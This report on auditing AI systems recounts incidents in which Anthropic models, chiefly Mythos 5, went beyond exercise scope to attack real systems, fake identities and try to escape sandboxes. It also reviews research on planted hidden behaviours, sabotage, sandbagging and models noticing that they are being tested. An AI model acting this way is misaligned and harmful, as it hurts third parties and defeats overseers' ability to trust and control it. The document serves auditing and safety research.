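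In another experiment, Anthropic restarted the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, with or without the added evidence. If the belief that it was in a simulation had been driving its actions, weakening that belief should have made it stop more often.

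A line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from publishing by its original route, but in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to publish instead. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and attributes the behavior to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task.

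The replays also undermined a hopeful sign from July. Anthropic had pointed out that its most recent model, the research model, was the one that stopped by itself, though it warned against reading much into three incidents. When Anthropic replayed that run from the moment the model recognized a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck.

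The explanation determines what to fix. If the fault was only operational, sealing off the test environment would be enough. Anthropic still believes that doing so would have prevented the incidents. If the models also behaved badly, developers need to test for the same behavior wherever the models work, including where they have real internet access.

### Why the pre-release audits gave no warning

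Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier reports on its models. But it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that contained mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. Running the existing tests more often would not have covered this situation.

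One existing result pointed in the right direction. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early training tasks designed to teach the model to respect limits. The version without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic chose to release that version because employees found it much more usable.

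Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left out the training tasks. In a later experiment, a version of the model trained with a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1.

The decision resembles one OpenAI made in April 2025, when it gave more weight to users' favorable reaction than to a vague warning. Running the evaluations more times might have shown whether the decline was real.

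Another possible warning sign in the transcripts was that, in three of the four incidents, the model had trouble reaching its assigned target or lost access to it before turning to real systems. An automatic alert whenever a target went offline could have drawn staff's attention to these runs. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each exercise is solvable in principle and to check the network isolation before every evaluation. It also wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", so that the limit still applies if the setup is wrong.

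### The test that Anthropic added

Anthropic has since added a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lies outside the stated scope, on a simulated internet. An AI auditor runs the scenario and tries to draw out bad behavior. The test records whether the model takes any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting harmful software or breaking into a third party's system.

Anthropic also built a set of ordinary programming tasks that a model cannot finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment where it works. The table shows Anthropic's published results for both tests.

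| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The capture-the-flag test would clearly have flagged Mythos 5, but Anthropic designed the test around that model's behavior, so this is the minimum to expect of it.

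Opus 4.7 is a known positive that is harder to detect. It attacked a real company in four runs, but it took a severely harmful action in only 22% of the test runs. At that rate, ten runs would have a 92% chance of showing the behavior at least once, so the test is sensitive enough if the auditor repeats it. But Anthropic hasn't published the rate of harmful runs at which a model would fail. If a single harmful run were enough, every model in the table would fail, including the newest ones.

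Anthropic emphasizes that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5. But on the capture-the-flag test they did worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so Mythos 5 looks more like an unusually bad model than the start of a steady improvement. The sandbox results show a clearer trend toward safer behavior in the newer models. Anthropic cautions that its tests may not rank the models precisely, because the results depend on details of the automated auditor.

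Anthropic has several reservations about these rates. They are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because the auditor actively looks for ways to make a model misbehave. Nobody knows how often real users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits. The models took severely harmful actions only after stating that some or all of the situation was fake. They were right, so it is hard to know whether they would act the same way against real systems.

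The newer models may also have behaved better because they recognized they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the difference comes from improved training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated.

A third test simulated parts of the attack on Hugging Face in simplified form. None of the eight models in the table carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38% of runs. This makes the clean results more informative, because it shows that the test can detect a model willing to carry out the attack.

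### METR's investigation

METR's investigation could provide an independent check on both the searches and Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended.

Searches turned up no published findings from this investigation. METR has published other work on Anthropic since then. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's August report and called their review relatively lightweight. METR's November 5 report covers how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research. It is separate from the investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its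 own development?*. The claim that the 481 million transcripts contained only four incidents therefore still rests on Anthropic's own search.

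## Experiments that measure what an audit can detect

Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents, but four is too few to estimate its sensitivity precisely. To get a better estimate, researchers can create their own known positives in an experiment called an auditing game. They train a model to misbehave in a particular way, give it to auditors who don't know what the behavior is, and count how often the auditors find it.

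### The hidden-objective experiment

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) proposed auditing games as a way to validate audits. The model in its experiment had learned to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring (reward hacking) and to conceal this aim. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the hidden aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But all four teams examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence about other failures. The success rate is also imprecise, because a different outcome for one team would have changed it from 75% to either 50% or 100%.

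People can play an auditing game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can play repeatedly, starting fresh each time. One agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal calculations. It solved the same game in only 13% of runs, partly because it tended to fixate on its first ideas. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%.

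If the runs had been independent, about four would have given a 42% chance that at least one succeeded. Anthropic pooled "many", so either the runs tended to miss the same things or the pooling step sometimes failed to pick the right answer. Anthropic used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated both figures.

Another of Anthropic's agents writes tests for a behavior that a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its tests could distinguish models that had the behavior from models that didn't. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviors, so running the agent again would probably not help much in those cases. A third agent looks for any worrying behavior and found seven of ten planted behaviors. However, a person has to review the many suspicious transcripts it produces.

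### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of known positives. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One version invents citations when asked for sources on AI safety, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behavior in two ways, with example conversations and with documents describing it. They then gave each model either weaker or stronger training against confessing.

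The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In each attempt, it questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools, or 896 attempts per set.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
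| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue, written in bulk by another AI model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus messages the model writes as if it were the user, collected in bulk | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus replies whose first words another AI model has chosen, collected in bulk | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters the model's internal calculations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

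Agents sometimes performed worse with more evidence. Those that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as other agents did, and half of them used their questions to follow up Petri's leads. The summaries directly described one model becoming increasingly excitable as a conversation went on, but agents mistook this for sycophancy. An audit can fail even when its tools are good, so an auditor should test the whole audit, including the person or agent who interprets the evidence.

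Because the agent audited every model 16 times, the results also show when repetition helps. The agent found a model's hidden skepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 15 of 16 with the tool that supplies the first words of replies. At those rates, an auditor would need about 43 runs with chat alone to have the same chance of finding it as in one run with the tool, and would end up with 430 guesses to check. But chat alone revealed an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, so a second run would probably catch the few misses.

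How the researchers planted a behavior mattered as much as the tools. The agent's success rate, averaged over all tools, was 51.3% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, but only 22.2% on models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 58% of runs overall, an average of about 85% on models trained on documents and 31% on the others.

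AuditBench does not measure false alarms. Every model has a planted behavior, the agent is told this, and it makes ten guesses whatever it finds. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate all ten guesses, even if nothing was wrong with the model.

### Tools developed since AuditBench

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) tests a small add-on that trains a model to describe its own learned behaviors. The AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the add-on and 53% with the next-best tool. But Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58% for their best tool, so the improvement may be much smaller than six points.

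*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested a similar add-on, which detected all seven planted behaviors. On the same models, introspection adapters missed some behaviors entirely and consistently reported wrong ones instead. With only seven behaviors tested, the newer add-on's perfect score is statistically compatible with a sensitivity as low as 65%. It also needs the data used to train the model, which a developer has but an outside auditor usually doesn't.

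In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) test for a suspected behavior by measuring how fast a model learns it, instead of relying on self-reports. They briefly train a small part of the model on blatant examples of the behavior. A model that already has the tendency should learn it faster than one that doesn't. To test the method, they planted five behaviors that appear only when the instructions say nobody will review the replies, and made a healthy counterpart for each model. Ten prompting techniques failed to tell the pairs apart, but training 5% of the parameters distinguished all five pairs.

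This method could help detect failures that appear only in circumstances an auditor hasn't thought of. But the auditor still has to suspect the behavior to supply examples of it. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a behavior or raises a false alarm.

A further test used seven AuditBench models in which the planted behavior showed clearly. This was sensible because if training had failed to produce the behavior, an auditor who found nothing would be right, but the experiment would record a miss. Anyone who plants a failure should therefore confirm that the model exhibits it before the audit begins.

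### Adding healthy models

An auditing game should include benign models, just as a trial of Anthropic's code reviewer should include harmless changes. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an Anthropic auditor five models based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and two were benign. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 transcripts per model and a summary report. The human auditor had two hours and identified all five correctly.

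Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time, or 10% if the guesser knew that there were three saboteurs. The auditor probably did much better than guessing, but three detections out of three are compatible with a sensitivity of 37%. The evidence about false alarms is even weaker, because it comes from only two correctly cleared cases.

Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the saboteurs. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its summaries of individual transcripts, but its overall report and average scores didn't reflect this for the other two models. All five models misbehaved in minor ways, and those incidents obscured the serious ones. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Auditors can easily do this every time, whatever the average score is.

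The saboteurs were fairly easy targets because they had no training in hiding what they did. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the research group FAR.AI. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one can. Two of the five models did this on some tests, and the other three were benign but had oddities that could make them look suspicious.

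The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the first phase and classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three benign ones. In the second phase they could also train the models, and after another 80 person-hours they classified two of the five correctly, as many as they would have by flagging every model.

Taylor and colleagues say that they can't estimate a detection rate from one team of auditors and so few models. Their most useful finding is that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance. This sometimes improved the benign models too, so it was an unreliable way to tell which models were sandbagging. But an auditor who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it is sandbagging, and can train it on a correct answer and test it again.

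### Whether planted failures resemble natural ones

A detection rate for planted failures applies to real ones only if the two are about equally hard to find. They may not be, since GPT-4o's flattery was not planted as a test, and the bugs that affected Claude were in the servers rather than the model.

Planted behaviors may be easier or harder to detect than those that arise unintentionally. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and recognizable part of a model's internal workings, which may make planted behaviors easier to find than those that develop gradually in ordinary training. Taylor and colleagues trained sandbagging directly into the models, as a malicious developer might, and think this may be harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by accident.

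A clean result is weaker evidence that a failure is absent when the audit's sensitivity is lower. If a failure has a 20% chance of being present and the audit has a 5% false-alarm probability, a clean result lowers that chance to 10% when the sensitivity is 58%, but only to 17% when the sensitivity is 22%. Both sensitivities come from AuditBench, but the first is for the best tool and the second is an average over all tools on the hardest models. An auditor who quotes only the first would overstate how much a clean result lowers the chance of a failure.

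A failure to detect planted behavior is easier to interpret than a success. An audit that misses saboteurs that make no effort to hide will probably miss subtler ones too, while catching them shows only that the audit can detect the easiest cases. Planted failures are also useful for comparing tools, provided they are planted in several ways. On AuditBench's hardest models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points, so the large differences in the table come mostly from the easier models.

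Auditors can reduce the problem by also using failures that arose naturally. Kane and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes falsely claims to have run code. An earlier search through many prompts had found this fault, but no prompts that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When the researchers trained 10% or less of the adjustable parameters, the model learned to make false claims about code much more readily than it learned the other two behaviors. With 5%, false claims about code reached 64% of their level under full training, and the other two behaviors reached 0% of theirs.

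Natural failures are also a biased sample, because auditors can use only those that somebody has already found. So it seems best to use both kinds and report the results separately.

### Estimating missed problems from two audits

Auditors can measure sensitivity by planting failures before or alongside a real audit. They can also estimate it without planting any, by comparing two real audits of the same system. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies the method to reviewers looking for defects in work done with AI.

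Suppose one audit finds 12 problems and another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first audit found 6 of the 10 problems that the second one found, so its sensitivity is about 60%. If its 12 problems are 60% of the total, there are 20 altogether. In general, the estimate is

total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

The two audits found 16 different problems between them, so about four remain. The second audit's sensitivity is 6/12, or 50%.

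The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. It would have been 24 if the audits had shared five problems instead of six, and about 17 if they had shared seven. An approximate 95% range for the total runs from the 16 already known to about 25. When two audits share at most one finding, as with the city's and the Comptroller's reviews of New York's bias audits, the method gives almost no information.

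The calculation assumes that the second audit is no more likely to find the problems the first one found than the ones it missed. This is often false, because some problems are easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 30 problems, and each audit has a 90% chance of finding each of 12 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 18 hard ones. On average, each audit would find 12.6 problems, and 9.9 would be found by both, which gives an estimate of 16 problems in total. Together the audits would find about 15, so the auditors would conclude that they had nearly finished when about half of the problems were still undiscovered.

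The estimate excludes any kind of problem that neither audit can find. Ten such problems in the first example would bring the true total to 30 and the first audit's sensitivity down to 40%, but the calculation would still give 20 and 60%. The first audit will also look more sensitive than it was if the second team reads the first team's report, because the second team will then tend to find the same problems, which increases the overlap.

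Other mistakes make the estimate too high. Two teams that divide the work between them will find few of the same problems, even if both are thorough. False alarms also tend to appear on only one list. If two of the unshared findings on each list were false, the correct estimate would be 10 × 8 / 6, or about 13 problems, instead of 20. Auditors should therefore confirm findings before calculating the estimate.

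*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem et al., 2026) expresses the value of a second reviewer as the chance that it catches a fault the first one missed. The paper's figures come from assumed inputs, but auditors could measure this chance with planted failures. Two real audits can't show how many problems both missed, whereas organizers who plant the failures have the full list and can count. If two audits each miss 40% of planted failures and their misses are independent, both should miss about 16%. If both miss 35%, the second audit adds very little, and using the same two teams' findings to estimate how many problems both missed in a real audit would give a number that is far too low.

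A related method estimates how likely the next conversation is to reveal a new kind of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) aims to keep this probability below a set limit. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once divided by the number of conversations tested. If 1,000 random conversations contain four kinds of failure that each occurred once, the next conversation has about a 0.4% chance of showing a new kind. The estimate leaves out any kind of failure that the labeler never recognizes.

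### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Two audits may share a blind spot because of how the model reacts to them. A language model's training includes text about tests of AI systems and tasks that resemble tests. When a conversation looks like a test, the model may therefore give the answer that a test would reward, which makes it look safer than it is. It could also do something harmful in an obviously invented scenario because it infers that nobody will be hurt, which makes it look more dangerous than it is.

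Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. The effect is hard to isolate, however. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 showed awareness of being evaluated for alignment in 14% of samples. Samples with this awareness contained less deception across all the test scenarios combined, but there was no consistent link within individual scenarios. Apollo therefore no longer regards the overall pattern as clear evidence that awareness made GPT-5 more honest.

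A made-up example shows how this can happen. In one scenario, the model mentions the test in 30% of samples and deceives in 1%. In another, it mentions the test in 5% and deceives in 10%. Within each scenario, the model deceives at the same rate whether or not it mentions the test. Yet if an auditor combines equal numbers of samples from both, the model deceives in 2.3% of the samples that mention the test and 6.2% of those that don't. The auditor has to compare samples within the same scenario or, better, change only how realistic a scenario is.

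OpenAI compared how recognizable different tests are as tests in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues). One copy of GPT-5.2 produced the conversations, and another classified each as a test or real use. One monitor also searched the first copy's written reasoning for signs that it thought it was in an alignment test, and a second monitor looked for reasoning about how its work would be overseen or graded.

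| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight or grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use of ChatGPT | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Real conversations with a new final reply | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a public programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

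The first column shows what GPT-5.2 could recognize when asked, not whether it noticed the tests unprompted or changed its behavior. Its classifications seemed to depend mostly on obvious features, such as exam-style questions. The other two columns are closer to what an auditor needs to know, but they cover only what the model wrote down, so the true rates could be higher.

Such measurements belong in an audit report next to the results they might affect. A clean result is weaker evidence if the model recognized the test in a quarter of runs than if it rarely did.

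### Tests built from real conversations

The second row of the table comes from a method that Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply. Automated graders check for known kinds of misbehavior, and a separate automated audit looks for new ones. After release, OpenAI can run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

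Grading a sample of real conversations avoids two common sources of systematic misses, because the questions are ones people actually ask and the model has little reason to think it is being tested. But the method measures only what the graders can recognize. It would not have exposed flattery in April 2025 unless a grader or an auditor had been able to identify it.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the rates in real use. In 13 cases, the rate had changed by at least half and the forecast could be compared with one from OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. The new method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while forecasts from the difficult prompts were right in 7, which is close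 to chance.

Assuming that nothing would change was a stronger baseline. The new method forecast GPT-5.4's rates better in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average accuracy was no better. Rates changed by at least half in 11 categories, and the method's forecast was better in eight of those. So the method is most useful when an update changes a model's behavior, though an auditor can't know beforehand which updates will.

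Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the rate in real use was 35.2. If OpenAI had set a limit of ten per 100,000, GPT-5.4 would have passed the test and then exceeded the limit in real use.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference from its real replies had to come from the test setup. The setup caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Auditors can use this comparison to check any test of this kind on the current model before an update arrives.

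Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, also gave Williams and colleagues a known, naturally occurring fault on which to test their automated audit. The audit found the behavior in a simulated release of that model. They call this limited evidence because it involves a single, fairly common fault.

The study left out business customers, programmers who use OpenAI's models through its API, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The method could miss a fault confined to any of these. The new model also writes only one reply in each conversation, so the method has the same limitation as OpenAI's earlier fixed-text tests. In preliminary trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those trials concerned overall rates and may be weak evidence about delusions that build up over an hour.

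Tasks in which a model uses tools are harder to replay, because the files and websites may have changed since the original session. In a trial with about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI's own staff, another AI model simulated the tools' responses, and a third model tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model had access to the original session, the code and similar records. Anthropic uses a similar measure, called the realism win rate, for its own audits of programming tasks.

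Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors agreed to its release. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They were right 64% of the time about which of two models would behave better. This is accurate enough to tell common faults from rare ones, but not to detect a small deterioration.

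Very rare failures are hard to detect by sampling conversations. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, and a 95% chance would take a sample of about 30 million. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated this kind of limit for eight sets of safety tests and found them large enough to provide good evidence about common harms, but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones. To detect those, an auditor has to seek out the situations where they are most likely, even though the model may then recognize the test more easily.

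## Revising an audit after a missed failure

It is tempting to respond to a missed failure by running the same audit more often, or by adding a test for exactly what went wrong. Either may be right, but nobody can tell without knowing why the audit missed the failure. A revision can follow these steps:

1. Confirm the failure by a signal that doesn't depend on the audit, because the report of a failure may itself be a false alarm.
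2. Diagnose the miss, because a larger sample, a new check and a shorter interval solve different problems.
3. Decide which earlier passes are now in doubt, because the same check may have passed other versions and products.
4. Carry out a look-back review of those passes to find out when the failure began and whom it harmed.
5. Test the revised check on known positives, known negatives and cases that nobody used to design it, because it may have a blind spot too.
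6. Run the old and new checks side by side, to separate changes in the system from changes in the measurement.
7. Reset the audit interval, because the old one rested on a wrong estimate of sensitivity.
8. Correct published claims, because people may still be relying on them.

A developer shouldn't wait until all eight steps are done before limiting the harm. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt on the night it recognized the problem with its April 2025 update. But the developer should keep a copy of the failing version, because it is the best available known positive.

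### Confirming the failure

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system as an example of auditing without an independent signal. Horizon produced false discrepancies in branch accounts, and auditors treated its output as the truth. More than 700 people who ran post offices were wrongly prosecuted.

For an AI system, independent signals include records of what happened to the people affected, complaints, and a review by someone who hasn't seen the audit's result. Complaints alone are weak confirmation. During Claude's 2026 regressions, for example, some users shared benchmark comparisons that turned out to use different sets of tasks.

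The US rules for inspecting food containers, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2008), let anyone who disputes a result request an appeal inspection, which a different person carries out with the next larger sample size. This works well if the original inspector was careless or unlucky, but not if both inspectors look for the wrong thing. A repeat audit of an AI system should therefore change the method as well as the auditor.

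The auditor should also write down beforehand what would count as confirmation. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) did this when it re-tested two Anthropic models for a statistical shift in their answers. To conclude that the shift was present, the plan required a p-value below 0.01 (a result that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time) and a measured range of at least 0.3, among other conditions. To conclude that it was absent, the plan required a p-value above 0.05 and a range below 0.2. Any other result was inconclusive.

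Allowing an audit to return "inconclusive" is useful after a missed failure, when a developer may want to treat a weak negative result as proof that the system doesn't have the problem. An inconclusive result is a reason to collect more data.

### Diagnosing the miss

The auditor can find out when the failure began by testing stored versions of the system from before and after the last audit. If it began after the audit, the audit missed nothing, and the remedy is to audit more often or to set a trigger for unscheduled audits. If it was already present, the auditor should check whether the audit covered the part of the system where it occurred. For example, Anthropic's July 2026 search probably missed an incident because it left out a batch of transcripts.

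If the audit covered the right part, the auditor can run the old check on a set of confirmed failures and count how many it flags. If it flags 6 of 20, its sensitivity to a single faulty conversation is around 30%, although with so few cases it could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. If it flags none of the 20, its sensitivity is at most about 14% with 95% confidence, and the auditor should suspect a systematic miss.

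Running the check several times on each case can show whether its misses are random or systematic. If it flags six of twenty cases on each run, the misses are random when the six vary and systematic when the same fourteen are always missed.

Bajaj divides blind spots into two kinds. A miss is *incidental* if the available signals could have revealed the failure but nobody had deployed the necessary check. It is *structural* if no calculation on the available signals could have distinguished the failing system from a healthy one. In both cases, the expected time to detection is infinite as long as the checks stay the same. People discover the failure only when someone adds a check, the harm becomes visible in another way, or a person reviews the outputs directly.

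OpenAI's miss in April 2025 was incidental, because the company had the flattering replies and could have graded them for flattery. Bajaj cites another example from a study of AI agents. Accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods, while the diversity of the outputs, which were available to compare, fell by a factor of 6.5. By contrast, OpenAI has no record of whether ChatGPT's advice turned out well for the people who followed it, so a failure visible only in those outcomes would be a structural miss.

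| What the auditor finds | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The failure began after the last audit | A shorter interval or a trigger |
| The audit left out the affected part of the system | A complete list of what the audit must cover |
| The old check flags some confirmed cases, and which ones varies between runs | A larger sample or a more sensitive check |
| The old check never flags the failure, but existing data would show it (incidental) | The missing check |
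| No existing data would show the failure (structural) | New evidence, such as expert judgments or follow-up of outcomes |

The distinction is useful, but the evidence in the paper is thin. Bajaj, an independent researcher working alone, collected 36 public incidents and labeled 19 "silent", meaning that no alert fired and people found the failure through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. An engineer separately labeled 20 incidents and agreed with Bajaj on all of them, but this agreement covered only the type of failure, not whether it was silent. Five of the 19 silent incidents were failures of the evaluation itself, which the paper counts as silent by definition.

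The boundary between structural and incidental misses is also unclear. TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models, had a bug that Bajaj classifies as structural because all the usual measurements looked healthy during training. Yet a contributor found the bug by comparing the code with a published specification that had been available all along, so the miss could just as well count as incidental. Auditors should look for evidence beyond their usual measurements before they call a miss structural, especially since that label makes it easy to excuse the miss.

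### When a larger sample helps

Suppose an auditor runs an automated check on 400 randomly chosen conversations a quarter. The failure occurs in 0.5% of conversations, and the check recognizes it 30% of the time. The probability that the audit detects the failure is

1 − (1 − 0.005 × 0.3)<sup>400</sup> = 45%.

The table shows the effect of some possible changes, with the expected delay calculated from the earlier formula.

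| Change | Probability of detection per audit | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 154 days |
| Triple the sample to 1,200 conversations | 84% | 63 days |
| Triple the sensitivity to 0.9 | 84% | 63 days |
| Check 400 conversations every month | 45% | 51 days |
| Triple the sample, if the check scores this failure as acceptable | 0% | Unlimited |

Tripling the sample and tripling the check's sensitivity are equally good at detecting the failure, but the larger sample creates more work. If the check wrongly flags 2% of healthy conversations, 400 conversations produce about eight false alarms and 1,200 produce about 24. Either way, the flags should include about two real failures. The more sensitive check is therefore better, unless its extra sensitivity comes from flagging much weaker signals.

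The last row applies when the check scores the failure as acceptable. For example, if a chatbot reassures people about dangerous drug combinations, a grader that rewards a reassuring tone will accept all of these replies, whether the auditor gives it 400 conversations or 400,000.

An average sensitivity of 0.3 can result from a mixture of the two situations. The grader might recognize all of the blunt dangerous replies, which make up three in ten, and none of the polite ones. Tripling the sample would then give an 84% chance of finding a blunt reply and still no chance of finding a polite one. Finding the blunt replies might lead the auditor to the polite ones, but only if somebody reads the flagged conversations and asks what else the grader would miss.

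### Deciding which earlier passes are in doubt

Every pass from the old check, including passes for other products, is in doubt if the failure could have been present at the time. Passes on checks for unrelated failures can stand, unless those checks relied on the same faulty grader, data or test environment.

Some of these passes are still useful. In the earlier example, a pass lowered the chance of a failure from 20% to 2.6%, assuming the audit had a sensitivity of 90%. If the true sensitivity was 45%, the chance after a pass was about 13%. The auditor can use these revised figures to decide which passes to re-examine first, starting with products where a failure would do the most harm.

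A fault in shared equipment can cast doubt on audits of several companies at once. According to a commentary in SC Media, Irregular, which built the exercises behind Anthropic's incidents, later said that its customers' public disclosures all traced back to one problem in a single test scenario. For OpenAI, one of these customers, a fictional target had the same name as a real domain, and the model attacked the real site.

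SC Media argues that contracts for AI testing should require a tester who finds a serious defect in its setup to notify every customer whose runs passed through that setup, even if the defect was found during another customer's test. Most contracts require the tester to notify a customer only about problems in that customer's own engagement.

### The look-back review and the records it needs

A look-back review should start with a complete list of the records in question, so that the auditor can later confirm that the search covered all of them. The auditor can search the records using a draft of the revised check together with human readers. This search comes before the full test of the revised check because it supplies many of the test cases. If the test shows that the draft missed many cases, the auditor has to search again.

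If a failure persisted once it had started, the auditor can find when it began with a binary search over the old versions, like the one for a harmful line in a prompt. For twelve monthly versions, this takes at most four rounds.

None of this works if nobody can say which setup each run used. SC Media lists what a tester should record for every evaluation run:

- the date
- the version of the test environment
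- the network access actually in force
- the list of permitted targets
- the model and its safeguards
- whether other customers shared the environment
- an identifier for the stored evidence.

The auditor should record what access the system actually had, because its instructions may be wrong. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access when it did. The auditor should also store how the sample was drawn and the version of each check, including the exact instructions to any AI grader.

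Sidhu and colleagues add that investigators need organizational records as well as technical ones. The technical records cover how people used the system, what an AI agent did, and how its tasks or permissions changed. The organizational records cover design changes after release, the developer's documented safeguards and risk assumptions, and who approved what. These can show whether a missed failure began with a poor decision, such as Anthropic's release of a version of Mythos 5 trained without some of the tasks on respecting limits.

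The records should also cover suppliers. Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 practitioners to assess 43 robustness-audit requirements drawn from published research. The practitioners' comments added one requirement to the list, on external components and supply chains.

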